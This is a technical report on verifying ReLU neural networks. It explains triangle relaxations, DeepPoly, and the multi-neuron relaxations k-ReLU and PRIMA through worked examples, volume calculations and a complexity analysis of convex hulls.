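# Joint convex relaxations of several ReLUs: k-ReLU and PRIMA

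## What problem do joint ReLU relaxations address?

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network meets a stated requirement for every input in some set. Unlike testing, a proof covers the inputs in the set that nobody has tried, including those an adversary would pick. Joint ReLU relaxations make such proofs succeed more often. They deal with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the component of common networks that makes the mathematics hard. A ReLU returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise.

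### Networks and robustness

A feedforward ReLU network alternates affine layers and ReLU layers. An affine layer turns a vector v into Wv + b, where the matrix W and the vector b are learned in training. A ReLU layer applies y = max(0, x) to each entry separately. These entries are the layer's neurons, and throughout, x is the input to a ReLU and y is its output. Convolutions are affine layers with a special W, so they need no separate treatment. A classifier ends with one score per class and picks the class with the highest score.

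Most of this literature tries to prove robustness. Take an image v that the network puts in class c, and a small number ε. The allowed inputs are all images v' in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε, written ‖v' − v‖∞ ≤ ε, where the maximum norm ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute entry of a vector. The network is robust at v if

score_c(v') − score_j(v') > 0

for every allowed v' and every class j other than c. Checking the allowed images one by one is hopeless. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, count 784 pixels in an image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, so that even two permitted values per pixel make 2^784 images.

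Verifiers can handle other requirements in the same way. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that a prototype network for avoiding collisions between unmanned aircraft always outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruding aircraft is far enough away.

### Soundness, completeness and the cost of case splitting

A verifier must be sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true. Otherwise it could pass a network that an attacker can fool. The methods below replace the set of values a network can take with a larger, simpler set, called a relaxation. A relaxation is sound if it leaves out no value the network can take. Sound verifiers that use relaxations may fail to certify an image that is robust, but they never certify one that is not (Roth, 2021, *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification*).

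A complete verifier decides every property, given enough time. An incomplete verifier gives up some precision for speed, so it may fail to prove a property that is true.

Complete verification takes a lot of computation because some ReLUs can return either their input or zero, depending on the network's input. Suppose a verifier knows that the value entering a ReLU stays between l and u over the allowed inputs. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU always returns its input, and if u ≤ 0, it always returns zero. In both cases it is linear over the allowed inputs and is called stable. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is called unstable, and no single linear formula describes it.

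The exact remedy is to split the problem in two at an unstable ReLU, with x ≥ 0 and y = x in one copy and x ≤ 0 and y = 0 in the other. Once every ReLU has a fixed case, the network is one affine function and the check is easy. But each unstable ReLU can double the number of copies, so n of them lead to 2^n copies in the worst case, which is more than a billion for n = 30. Katz and colleagues proved the decision problem NP-complete, so it is very unlikely that any algorithm avoids exponential growth on all networks.

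In practice the growth is often milder. Complete verifiers mostly use branch and bound, which splits one ReLU at a time, computes new bounds for both halves, and drops a half once its bounds are tight enough to verify it. Fixing one ReLU may also fix others, so *Learning to Split* (2025) trains a policy to choose the order of splits. Even so, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports that Reluplex, the complete verifier of Katz and colleagues, could need several hours to find the smallest harmful perturbation of one input for a network of 300 neurons.

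### The triangle relaxation

The alternative to splitting is to accept some imprecision at each unstable ReLU. Over the interval from l to u, the pairs (x, y) that a ReLU can produce form a bent line, flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rising to (u, u). A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, and the convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it. The convex hull of the bent line is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, wrote it as three inequalities:

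- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

The triangle is the smallest sound convex relaxation of a single ReLU that uses only its input x, its output y, and the bounds l and u. A sound relaxation must contain the triangle's three corners because they are input-output pairs of the ReLU, and any convex set that contains the corners contains the whole triangle. This report also calls the triangle relaxation 1-ReLU.

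The triangle relaxation gets looser as the bounds l and u widen. With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper inequality is y ≤ 0.5x + 1, so at x = 0, where the ReLU returns 0, the triangle allows any y from 0 to 1. The triangle's area is −lu/2, which is 2 here, and halving both bounds cuts it to a quarter.

### From a relaxed network to a proof

Replacing each unstable ReLU with a triangle lets the verifier describe the network by linear constraints. The allowed inputs satisfy two inequalities per pixel, affine layers and stable ReLUs contribute equations, and each unstable ReLU contributes three inequalities. Minimising a linear expression under these constraints is a linear program (LP), which fast standard solvers can handle. To prove robustness, the verifier minimises score_c − score_j once for every competing class j.

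Every real computation of the network satisfies the constraints, but other combinations of values may satisfy them too, so the LP's minimum is at most the true minimum. If the LP's minimum is positive for every j, the image is robust. If it is zero or negative for some j, the result is inconclusive, because the minimum may occur at a combination of values that no input produces.

The verifier needs the bounds l and u before it can construct a triangle. It could also compute these with LPs, solving one minimisation and one maximisation per neuron, layer by layer. But practical networks can have millions of neurons, as Salman and colleagues point out, so most tools use faster methods to get the bounds.

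DeepPoly, a verifier introduced by Singh, Gehr and colleagues, keeps one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound for every neuron in terms of earlier neurons, plus numeric bounds l and u. The triangle relaxation of an unstable ReLU y = max(0, x) has two lower inequalities, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. DeepPoly keeps only the one that leaves the smaller area, which is y ≥ 0 when the bounds on x satisfy u ≤ −l and y ≥ x otherwise. If it kept both, and a later neuron added up the outputs of p unstable ReLUs with positive weights, there would be 2^p ways to combine their lower bounds.

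DeepPoly finds the numbers l and u by back-substitution, and a small example from the same paper makes the procedure clear. (The letters are changed here to fit the rest of the report.) Let the network have two inputs p and q, each between −1 and 1, and let

x1 = p + q, x2 = p − q, y1 = max(0, x1), y2 = max(0, x2), s = y1 + y2.

Both x1 and x2 range from −2 to 2, so both ReLUs are unstable, with upper bounds y1 ≤ 0.5x1 + 1 and y2 ≤ 0.5x2 + 1. Each output is at most 2, and adding these maximum values gives s ≤ 4. DeepPoly's back-substitution inserts numeric bounds only at the end. It first uses the linear bounds to get s ≤ 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 2, then replaces x1 and x2 by their definitions. The q terms cancel, leaving s ≤ p + 2, and inserting p ≤ 1 gives s ≤ 3.

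DeepPoly uses the same trick for the final comparison. The complete example has a second hidden layer and two output scores, for which DeepPoly finds the ranges 1 to 5.5 and 0 to 2. These ranges overlap, so they don't show which score is larger. When DeepPoly instead treats the difference of the scores as one more neuron and substitutes back to the inputs, a shared term cancels and the lower bound of the difference is 1, which proves the property.

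### Polytopes and their two descriptions

The triangle, the box of allowed inputs and the feasible set of the LP are all polytopes, which are bounded convex sets with flat sides. A polytope can be described by a list of linear inequalities (the constraint description) or by a list of its corners (the vertex description). The square with both coordinates between −1 and 1 has the constraint description x1 ≤ 1, x1 ≥ −1, x2 ≤ 1, x2 ≥ −1 and the vertex description (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1). Both lists have four entries for the square, but a cube in n dimensions has 2n inequalities and 2^n corners.

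Which description is more convenient depends on the operation. To intersect the square with the half-plane x1 + x2 ≤ 1, one only adds a fifth inequality to the constraint description, but in the vertex description one has to work out that (1, 0) and (0, 1) replace the corner (1, 1). Convex hulls are easier to form in the vertex description. To form the hull of the square and the point (2, 0), one adds the point to the list of corners, whereas in the constraint description one has to replace x1 ≤ 1 with x1 + x2 ≤ 2 and x1 − x2 ≤ 2. The hull of two polytopes is formed the same way, by combining their lists of corners and dropping any point that is no longer a corner. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2022) note in *PRIMA* that translating from either description to the other is NP-hard in general.

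To relax a ReLU, the verifier intersects the set of inputs with x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0, then takes the convex hull of the two pieces together with their outputs. The LP solver needs the result as inequalities. For a single ReLU, this is easy to do by hand and gives the triangle relaxation. With several ReLUs at once, converting between vertices and inequalities becomes the largest part of the computation.

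### What separate relaxations lose

In the example above, DeepPoly proved s ≤ 3, but the true maximum of s is 2. When both ReLUs are active, s = (p + q) + (p − q) = 2p ≤ 2, and when only one is active, s is p + q or p − q, which is also at most 2. An LP with both full triangles also returns 3, so the inequality that DeepPoly drops does not cause the gap. The LP reaches 3 at p = 1 and q = 0, where x1 = x2 = 1 and each triangle allows an output of 1.5, although the ReLU returns 1.

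The point (1, 1.5) belongs to the first triangle because it is three quarters of the corner (2, 2) plus one quarter of the corner (−2, 0). But x1 can equal 2 only if p = q = 1, and −2 only if p = q = −1. In both cases x2 = 0, so any average of them also has x2 = 0, whereas the LP solution has x2 = 1. Neither triangle can exclude this combination, because one contains only x1 and y1 and the other only x2 and y2. The LP encodes how x1 and x2 depend on p and q, but the triangles bound the outputs without using this dependence.

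The loss of precision grows with the size of the network. Müller and colleagues observe that relaxing a layer's neurons separately gives a region whose volume exceeds that of the layer's joint convex hull by a factor exponential in the number of neurons, and that the error can compound from layer to layer. Rewriting the network does not always avoid this loss. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that no finite ReLU network computes the maximum of two numbers in a way that lets the triangle relaxation give exact bounds on every box of inputs.

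Salman and colleagues measured how much this matters on image classifiers. They used more than 22 CPU-years to solve LPs with the best possible relaxation of each neuron, and found that the smallest ε at which an attack succeeded was consistently 1.5 to 5 times larger than the largest ε they could certify. A weak attack could also produce such a gap. But where they had exact answers to compare against, the best single-neuron relaxation still fell well short of them, which suggests that the relaxation is responsible. A verifier that treats each ReLU separately can be at most as precise as the triangle relaxation, a limit they named the convex relaxation barrier.

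k-ReLU and PRIMA get past this barrier by relaxing small groups of ReLUs from the same layer together. *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir et al., NeurIPS 2019) introduced k-ReLU, where k is the number of ReLUs in a group. PRIMA (POPL 2022) builds on k-ReLU. It replaces exact convex hulls with fast approximate ones so that it can use many overlapping groups, and it also handles activation functions other than ReLU. Both methods take their input bounds from DeepPoly, and Gagandeep Singh, Markus Püschel and Martin Vechev co-wrote the papers on all three. Both are still incomplete. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proved that for some networks, even the exact convex hull of each individual layer does not give exact bounds on the output.

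## What does relaxing several ReLUs together capture?

In the small network with inputs p and q, separate triangles allowed the false outputs y1 = y2 = 1.5 at x1 = x2 = 1, because neither triangle included the relation between x1 and x2. A joint relaxation puts x1, x2, y1 and y2 into the same inequalities.

### One constraint on two ReLUs

In that network p = (x1 + x2)/2 and q = (x1 − x2)/2. Both stay between −1 and 1, so the sum and the difference of x1 and x2 stay between −2 and 2. That is the same as saying

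|x1| + |x2| ≤ 2,

which describes a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The triangles use only the bounds −2 and 2 on each input, so they treat the inputs as if they could fill the whole square around the diamond, which has twice its area.

Singh and colleagues open the k-ReLU paper with this diamond. Its joint constraint follows from one identity. For every number x,

2·max(0, x) − x = |x|,

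since the left side is 2x − x = x when x is positive and 0 − x = −x when it is negative. Replacing |x1| by 2y1 − x1 and |x2| by 2y2 − x2 turns the diamond itself into a statement about inputs and outputs:

2y1 + 2y2 − x1 − x2 ≤ 2.

The 2-ReLU relaxation consists of this joint constraint and the four lower inequalities y1 ≥ 0, y1 ≥ x1, y2 ≥ 0 and y2 ≥ x2. It does not need the triangles' upper inequalities, because these constraints imply them. Adding y1 ≥ 0 to y1 ≥ x1 gives 2y1 ≥ x1, and subtracting that from the joint constraint leaves 2y2 ≤ x2 + 2, which is the second triangle's upper inequality. The first triangle's upper inequality follows in the same way.

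One of the NeurIPS reviewers of Singh and colleagues could not see how the paper's general formula leads to so simple a constraint, and asked for a derivation in the appendix. The published appendix contains only the proof of a theorem. The identity above supplies the missing constraint, but it doesn't yet show that the five inequalities describe the convex hull, the smallest sound choice. For that one can list the corners. In four dimensions, four inequalities that hold with equality fix a point, so with five inequalities there are five candidates, one for each inequality left out:

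| Inequality left out | Corner (x1, x2, y1, y2) |
|---|---|
| 2y1 + 2y2 − x1 − x2 ≤ 2 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| y1 ≥ 0 | (2, 0, 2, 0) |
| y1 ≥ x1 | (−2, 0, 0, 0) |
| y2 ≥ 0 | (0, 2, 0, 2) |
| y2 ≥ x2 | (0, −2, 0, 0) |

The two ReLUs actually produce all five of these values, at the centre of the diamond and at its four corners. Any convex set that contains the real values therefore contains this polytope. The polytope also contains every real value, because the inequalities are sound, so it is the convex hull of those values. It has five corners and five facets (flat sides), which makes it the four-dimensional counterpart of a triangle or a tetrahedron.

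The joint constraint gives y1 + y2 ≤ 1 + (x1 + x2)/2 = 1 + p, which is at most 2. This bound equals the true maximum of s, which the triangle relaxations could not establish.

Adding the two upper inequalities of the triangles gives y1 + y2 ≤ 2 + z/2, where z = x1 + x2. The joint constraint gives y1 + y2 ≤ 1 + z/2, which is tighter by 1 for every z. Singh and colleagues illustrate this gain by plotting the possible outputs against z. They describe the outputs that the triangles allow as independent of z, which isn't quite right, because the triangles' upper bound on y1 + y2 increases with z.

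The diamond is unusually simple. Müller and colleagues work through a variant with its top cut off at x2 ≤ 1.2. Their relaxation has the five inequalities above and a sixth, y2 ≤ 0.375x2 + 0.75, which is the upper inequality of the second triangle for the new bounds. The joint constraint no longer implies this inequality. At x2 = 0, the joint constraint allows y2 up to 1, while the triangle allows only 0.75. A joint relaxation therefore generally needs both joint and triangle constraints.

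### How much smaller the relaxation is

Write e1 = y1 − max(0, x1) for the amount by which a relaxed output exceeds the correct one, and e2 likewise. Both are at least zero, by the lower inequalities. Since 2y − x = 2e + |x|, the upper inequalities of the triangles become

e1 ≤ 1 − |x1|/2 and e2 ≤ 1 − |x2|/2,

and the joint constraint becomes

e1 + e2 ≤ 1 − (|x1| + |x2|)/2.

The triangles bound each output's error separately, while the joint relaxation bounds the sum of the two errors. At x1 = x2 = 0, both outputs can be off by 1 under the triangles, but under the joint relaxation the two errors can add up to at most 1. On the edge of the diamond, where |x1| + |x2| = 2, the joint relaxation is exact. The point x1 = x2 = 1 lies on that edge, so the joint relaxation excludes the false value 1.5 there.

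These formulas also give the volumes. For a fixed pair (x1, x2), the triangles leave a rectangle of possible errors and the joint relaxation leaves a right triangle. To integrate their areas over the diamond, set a = |x1|/2 and b = |x2|/2. The four quadrants contribute equally, and the change of variables brings another factor of 4, so both integrals run over a, b ≥ 0 with a + b ≤ 1 and carry a factor of 16:

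- triangles within the diamond: 16 ∫∫ (1 − a)(1 − b) da db = 16 · 5/24 = 10/3
- joint relaxation: 16 ∫∫ (1 − a − b)²/2 da db = 16 · 1/24 = 2/3

The joint relaxation has one fifth of the volume of the triangle relaxations, even when the triangles are restricted to the inputs that can occur. Without that restriction, their volume is 2 · 2 = 4.

With three ReLUs whose inputs satisfy |x1| + |x2| + |x3| ≤ 2, the same calculation gives a ratio of 47. This is a small instance of the exponential gap that Müller and colleagues describe for whole layers. The example also shows why constraining pairs is not always enough. Any two of the three inputs again range over a diamond, so the two-ReLU constraint applies to each pair. At x1 = x2 = x3 = 0, the triangles allow y1 + y2 + y3 to reach 3, the three pair constraints together allow 1.5, and the joint constraint on all three allows 1. The true sum is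 0, but no convex relaxation can bound it below 1 at that point, because the inputs (2, 0, 0) and (−2, 0, 0) average to (0, 0, 0) and their output sums, 2 and 0, average to 1.

### No gain when the inputs fill a box

Suppose instead that x1 can take any value between l1 and u1 regardless of x2, and x2 can take any value between l2 and u2 regardless of x1. The inputs then fill a box, and relaxing the two ReLUs together is no tighter than using the two triangles separately.

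The reason is that every input-output pair (x1, y1) of the first ReLU can occur with every pair (x2, y2) of the second. The set of possible values is therefore a product G1 × G2, where G1 and G2 are the two bent lines, and the convex hull of a product is the product of the convex hulls. The product of the hulls contains the hull of the product because it is convex and contains G1 × G2. For the converse, take a point (g, h) in the product of the hulls. Then g is an average of points g_i of G1 with weights λ_i, and h is an average of points h_j of G2 with weights μ_j. The pair (g, h) is the average of the points (g_i, h_j) with weights λ_i μ_j, which are non-negative and add up to 1. These points lie in G1 × G2, so (g, h) lies in its hull.

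The same argument works for any number of ReLUs. Salman and colleagues reached this conclusion more generally. As Roth restates their condition, relaxing each output separately over a box of inputs is optimal whenever no two outputs depend on the same input. Every activation function that acts on one entry at a time meets this condition.

All of a joint relaxation's gain therefore comes from relations between the inputs. The diamond's constraint would be unsound on the full square, where x1 = x2 = 2 gives y1 = y2 = 2 and a left side of 8 − 4 = 4. It is valid only because no choice of p and q makes both inputs large at once. In a first layer, two ReLUs can have inputs that depend on different pixels, as distant neurons of a convolution may. Such inputs fill their box, so grouping the two ReLUs gains nothing.

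### A property that the triangles cannot prove

Singh and colleagues extend the diamond to a complete network. It has the inputs p and q and the ReLUs y1 and y2 from before, and then a second layer with

x7 = y1 + 2y2, x8 = y2 + 1.5, x9 = max(0, x7), x10 = max(0, x8),

where x9 and x10 are the outputs. (The names x7 to x10 are the paper's own.) The property to prove is that x9 ≤ 4 for all inputs.

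DeepPoly starts from y1 ≤ 0.5x1 + 1 and y2 ≤ 0.5x2 + 1, which give x7 ≤ 0.5x1 + x2 + 3. Substituting x1 = p + q and x2 = p − q gives x7 ≤ 1.5p − 0.5q + 3. The right side is largest at p = 1 and q = −1, where it equals 5. An LP with both full triangles also gives 5, because at that input, where x1 = 0 and x2 = 2, the triangles allow the correct y2 = 2 together with y1 = 1, although the true y1 is 0. Since x7 is never negative, the second ReLU layer passes it on unchanged, and the final bound is x9 ≤ 5.

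With the joint constraint, the proof takes one line. It gives y1 + y2 ≤ 1 + p ≤ 2, and it implies y2 ≤ 0.5x2 + 1 ≤ 2, so

x7 = (y1 + y2) + y2 ≤ 2 + 2 = 4.

The network reaches 4 at p = 1 and q = −1, so the bound is exact. The caption of the paper's figure gives the property as x9 ≤ 2, which must be a slip, because that property is false. The text has a similar slip: it gives one edge of the diamond as x3 − x4 ≤ −2 (x3 and x4 are the paper's names for x1 and x2), which would rule out the input p = q = 0. The figure correctly has x3 − x4 ≤ 2.

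The joint relaxation doesn't improve the bounds on the other output, x8. Both methods give 1.5 to 3.5, which is its exact range. The expression for x8 contains only one ReLU output, y2. The real pairs (x2, y2) include all three corners of the second triangle, so every sound convex relaxation, joint or not, must contain that whole triangle in its projection onto x2 and y2. A joint constraint helps only with expressions that combine several ReLU outputs, or ReLU outputs with other neurons' inputs. Affine layers usually form such combinations, with hundreds of terms instead of the two in this example.

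A tighter relaxation in one layer can also remove relaxation error in the next. Suppose x7 had an additional bias of −4. The triangles would give it an upper bound of 1, so its ReLU would count as unstable and the verifier would have to relax it. The joint constraint would lower the upper bound to 0, so the ReLU would always return zero and need no relaxation.

### The general definition

The general construction starts from a convex set S that contains all values the neurons can take up to the inputs of the current ReLU layer. In kPoly, the verifier built on k-ReLU, S comes from DeepPoly. The layer has n ReLUs y_i = max(0, x_i), and S does not yet restrict their outputs.

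Each ReLU has two linear cases:

- C_i⁺ = {x_i ≥ 0, y_i = x_i}
- C_i⁻ = {x_i ≤ 0, y_i = 0}

In a group J of k ReLUs, each ReLU is either active or inactive, which gives 2^k combinations. Intersecting the half-spaces for one combination gives a polyhedron Q, on which the whole group is linear. Q_J denotes the collection of these polyhedra.

The best convex relaxation of the layer takes all n ReLUs as one group:

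S_best = conv( ⋃ (S ∩ Q), over all Q in Q_J with J = {1, …, n} ).

Here conv is the convex hull. The formula splits S into up to 2^n pieces, attaches the correct outputs to each piece and takes the convex hull of their union. Singh and colleagues call this hull practically infeasible to compute.

The k-ReLU relaxation divides the n ReLUs into disjoint groups of size k. For each group J it uses an input region P_J, a polytope that contains S but has constraints only on the inputs of that group. The group's relaxation is

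K_J = conv( ⋃ (P_J ∩ Q), over all Q in Q_J ),

and the relaxation of the layer is

S_k = S ∩ (the intersection of K_J over all groups J).

The triangle relaxation S_1 is the case k = 1, where P_J is the interval l_i ≤ x_i ≤ u_i. For larger groups, kPoly builds P_J from octahedral constraints, which bound the inputs and their sums and differences.

In the diamond example, the two axes cut P_J, the diamond, into four right triangles, one for each Q. Each triangle has one corner at the centre and two at corners of the diamond. Attaching the outputs to these corners and removing duplicates gives the five corners in the table above, which is how the formula produces the simple constraint.

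Two approximations separate S_k from S_best. First, the groups are small, so a relation between ReLUs in different groups constrains the outputs only through S. Second, P_J may be larger than the set of input values that S allows for the group. Roth points out that finding this set exactly would take too much computation. The relaxation is still the best one for the given S, groups and input regions, but if these are chosen poorly, it can be no better than the triangle relaxation.

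### Is a joint relaxation always strictly tighter?

The k-ReLU relaxation is never looser than the triangle relaxation. Every point used to form K_J consists of inputs and their exact ReLU outputs, with each x_i between l_i and u_i, so it lies in the triangle of every ReLU in the group. The triangles are convex, so they also contain the hull K_J.

Theorem 3.1 of the k-ReLU paper states that for k > 1, S_k is strictly smaller than S_1 if P_J is strictly smaller than the box of input intervals for at least one group J. One NeurIPS reviewer judged the paper's theoretical results "accurate (albeit unsurprising)". S_k is indeed contained in S_1, but the two can be equal even when the theorem's condition holds.

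Mao and colleagues use a toy network that feeds one number t between −1 and 1 into two ReLUs and returns the difference of their outputs. Since x1 = x2 = t, the output f = y1 − y2 is always 0. The set S is the segment x1 = x2 from −1 to 1. The triangles allow each ReLU output to lie anywhere between max(0, t) and (t + 1)/2, so at t = 0 they allow y1 = 1/2 together with y2 = 0, and they only bound f between −1/2 and 1/2. If the group's input region is the segment itself, the joint relaxation forces y1 = y2 and gives the exact answer, f = 0.

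Now give the group a looser input region: the box with both inputs between −1 and 1, cut only by x1 − x2 ≤ 1.9. This region contains S, as soundness requires. It is also strictly smaller than the box, since it leaves out the corner (1, −1), so the condition of the theorem holds. But the joint relaxation still contains every point that the triangles allow. The set S_1 is the hull of five points, written as (x1, x2, y1, y2):

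- (−1, −1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1), which are real values of the network
- (0, 0, 1/2, 0), which is the midpoint of (1, 0, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 0, 0)
- (0, 0, 0, 1/2), which is the midpoint of (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 0, 0)

The four points used to form the two midpoints are correct input-output values, and their inputs satisfy x1 − x2 ≤ 1.9 because the largest value of x1 − x2 among them is 1. So K_J contains all five points and therefore all of S_1. Hence S_2 = S_1, and the bounds on f stay at −1/2 and 1/2.

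The proof correctly shows that K_J is strictly smaller than the combined triangles, since K_J excludes inputs near (1, −1). Its last step intersects both with S and wrongly assumes that the results still differ. Here S already excludes the inputs near (1, −1), so the two intersections are equal. The cut removes the point (0, 0, 1/2, 0) only if its upper bound on x1 − x2 is less than 1.

The counterexample is weak evidence against kPoly on this network, because DeepPoly would find x1 − x2 = t − t = 0, which makes the joint relaxation exact. Deeper in a large network, though, DeepPoly's bounds on sums and differences are looser, and the joint relaxation may gain nothing from a relation between two inputs that those bounds barely capture. Singh and colleagues are more careful in the sentence after the theorem, where they call a k-ReLU relaxation "typically strictly more precise".

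### Relations that k-ReLU leaves out

k-ReLU forms its groups from unstable ReLUs only, so it misses relations between an unstable ReLU and a stable neuron. Mao and colleagues show this with the maximum of two numbers p and q between 0 and 1, computed as

max(p, q) = q + max(0, p − q).

The network has one unstable ReLU, y = ReLU(x), whose input x = p − q lies between −1 and 1. A stable neuron passes q through unchanged. Because there is no other unstable ReLU to relax jointly with it, k-ReLU is the same as the triangle relaxation for every k. The triangle relaxation gives y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5, so q + y ≤ 0.5(p + q) + 0.5. This bound reaches 1.5, but the true maximum of q + y is 1.

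A constraint that also contains the stable neuron would close the gap. Since p ≤ 1, both p − q and 0 are at most 1 − q, so y ≤ 1 − q is sound and gives q + y ≤ 1. Mao and colleagues define a stronger relaxation that allows such constraints because it relaxes each output using all inputs of the layer. They prove that it gives exact bounds for the maximum of any number of inputs between 0 and 1 when the network computes the maximum pair by pair. Baader and colleagues had shown that no triangle relaxation can do this, even for two inputs.

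Grouping ReLUs within a layer does not help capture relations across layers. If the input region is exact, the convex hull of the whole layer gives exact bounds for a network with one hidden layer, because a linear expression reaches its maximum over the hull at a corner, and every corner is a value the network produces. Consistent with this, Baader and colleagues prove that every continuous piecewise linear function of one variable can be written as a network with a single ReLU layer for which multi-neuron relaxations give exact bounds. They leave open whether the triangle relaxation can do the same.

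With a second ReLU layer the argument fails, because the relaxation lets the next layer receive every point of the hull, including points that no input produces. Mao and colleagues give a network with two inputs between −1 and 1 whose first layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |y1 − 1| + |y2 − 1|. Its true minimum is 1, but at (1, 1) it would be 0. Every convex relaxation of the first layer must include (1, 1), so no method that relaxes one layer at a time can prove a lower bound above 0. Scaling up the last layer's weights makes the error arbitrarily large.

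### The effect on a nine-layer network

These examples have two or three ReLUs. To measure the effect in a deeper network, Singh and colleagues ran kPoly with k = 1, 2 and 3 on a fully connected MNIST classifier with 9 layers of 200 neurons each, allowing every pixel to change by up to ε = 0.015. They computed the volume of the output box, which is the product of the widths of the ranges that the verifier finds for the ten class scores. The tenth root of the volume is the geometric mean of the widths, which gives a typical width for one score.

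| k | Volume of the output box | Typical width of a score's range | Narrower than k = 1 by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 · 10^14 | 29 | – |
| 2 | 5.1 · 10^7 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 3.0 · 10^5 | 3.5 | 8.3 |

The paper describes the gains as 7 and 9 orders of magnitude. These figures are correct, but they are so large mostly because they multiply ten widths together. The range of each score is about 5 times narrower with pairs than with single ReLUs, and about 8 times narrower with triples. Going from pairs to triples narrows the ranges by another factor of 1.7, much less than going from single ReLUs to pairs.

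A factor of 5 can come from small gains in each layer. Narrower bounds shrink the next layer's relaxations and make some unstable ReLUs stable, so gains multiply with depth. If all nine layers contributed equally, each would need a gain of only about 1.2 times.

The volumes are for a single set of allowed inputs. They do not show whether the verifier can prove robustness for that set, because that depends on the differences between scores.

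## Why is the exact convex hull of a whole layer out of reach?

The best convex relaxation of a layer, S_best, has 2n dimensions, one for each input and one for each output of its n ReLUs. Computing it can take a lot of computation because of the number of pieces the ReLUs cut the input region into, the number of corners, or the number of inequalities in the result. Each of these can grow exponentially with n, and one can be very large while another stays small.

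### The number of pieces

Each unstable ReLU splits the input region along the hyperplane x_i = 0, so n of them create up to 2^n sign regions. The formula for S_best forms the hull from these regions. Merging all 2^n of them two at a time takes 2^n − 1 convex hull computations, which is about 1.3 · 10^30 for n = 100.

Some of these regions may be empty. If the network has only two inputs, each first-layer ReLU cuts the input plane along a line, and 100 lines divide it into at most 1 + 100 + 4950 = 5051 regions. But with the 784 pixels of an MNIST image as inputs, up to 784 ReLUs can produce every combination of signs. In later layers, the input region S is a relaxation, so it may contain sign regions that the network never reaches, and an exact hull over S has to include them.

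### Corners and projections

The verifier supplies S as a list of inequalities, while hull algorithms work from corners. A corner of an n-dimensional polytope is a point where n of its inequalities hold with equality. So n_c inequalities produce at most as many corners as there are ways to choose n of them, which gives the bound O(n_c^n) stated by Müller and colleagues. The upper bound theorem, described below, lowers the exponent to n/2, rounded down, but the bound is still exponential in n.

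Considering only a few neurons does not remove this difficulty, because the verifier then needs the projection of S onto the inputs of those neurons. Given the corners of S, one can project by deleting the unwanted coordinates. But if S is described by inequalities, one must eliminate the unwanted variables, and the textbook method pairs every inequality that bounds a variable from below with every one that bounds it from above. If 50 inequalities bound the variable from each side, eliminating it leaves 2,500 inequalities, and if those again split evenly for the next variable, the second elimination leaves more than 1.5 million. Most of them are redundant, but identifying which ones requires solving a linear program for each inequality, as Fukuda (2004) explains in *Frequently Asked Questions in Polyhedral Computation*.

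Maximizing a single linear expression over S takes one LP, and DeepPoly finds an upper bound on the maximum even faster. The exact projection takes much more computation because nobody knows in advance which expressions are needed, or how many. k-ReLU and PRIMA therefore use octahedral constraints instead.

### The number of inequalities in the result

Suppose all corners are known. The hull may still have too many facets to write down. The upper bound theorem, proved by McMullen, identifies the worst case: among all polytopes with n_v corners in d dimensions, the cyclic polytopes have the most facets. A cyclic polytope is the convex hull of n_v points on the curve (t, t², …, t^d). Fukuda gives the exact number of its facets for every d. A group of k ReLUs has d = 2k, and for even dimensions the formula simplifies to

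n_v/(n_v − k) · C(n_v − k, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. For k = 1 this is n_v, since a polygon has as many sides as corners. For k = 2 it is n_v(n_v − 3)/2. In general it grows like n_v^k/k!, so a hull in d dimensions can have on the order of n_v^⌊d/2⌋ facets, where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down.

An algorithm that lists the facets needs at least as much time as it takes to write them out. Chazelle (1993), in *An Optimal Convex Hull Algorithm in Any Fixed Dimension*, reached this limit with a running time of

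O(n_v log n_v + n_v^⌊d/2⌋).

No algorithm can have a better worst case. Seidel had reached the same bound more than a decade earlier for even dimensions, which include every 2k. The bound is for fixed d, and the factor hidden in the O may grow quickly with d.

The last column of this table applies the exact formula to a polytope with 100 corners.

| k | Sign regions, 2^k | Dimension, 2k | Exponent of n_v | Most facets with 100 corners |
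|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4,850 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 152,000 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 3,460,375 |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 5 | 60,990,020 |

Going from k = 3 to k = 5 multiplies the number of sign regions by 4 and the possible number of facets by 400. For a whole layer of n ReLUs, the exponent is n, and n_v also grows exponentially with n. With ten ReLUs and an input region with 2^10 corners, n_v^n is 2^100.

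### Short in one description, long in the other

The box shows how far such a bound can be from the actual value. When the inputs of k ReLUs fill a box, their joint hull is the product of k triangles, as the previous section showed. Each triangle contributes three inequalities, so the hull has 3k. Each corner of the hull combines one corner from each triangle, so there are 3^k corners.

For k = 5, that makes 15 facets and 243 corners. By the upper bound theorem, a ten-dimensional polytope with 243 corners could have more than 6 billion facets. For a layer of 100 ReLUs, the box gives 300 triangle inequalities and about 5 · 10^47 corners. An algorithm that starts from the corners would never finish, even though its output would be just those 300 inequalities.

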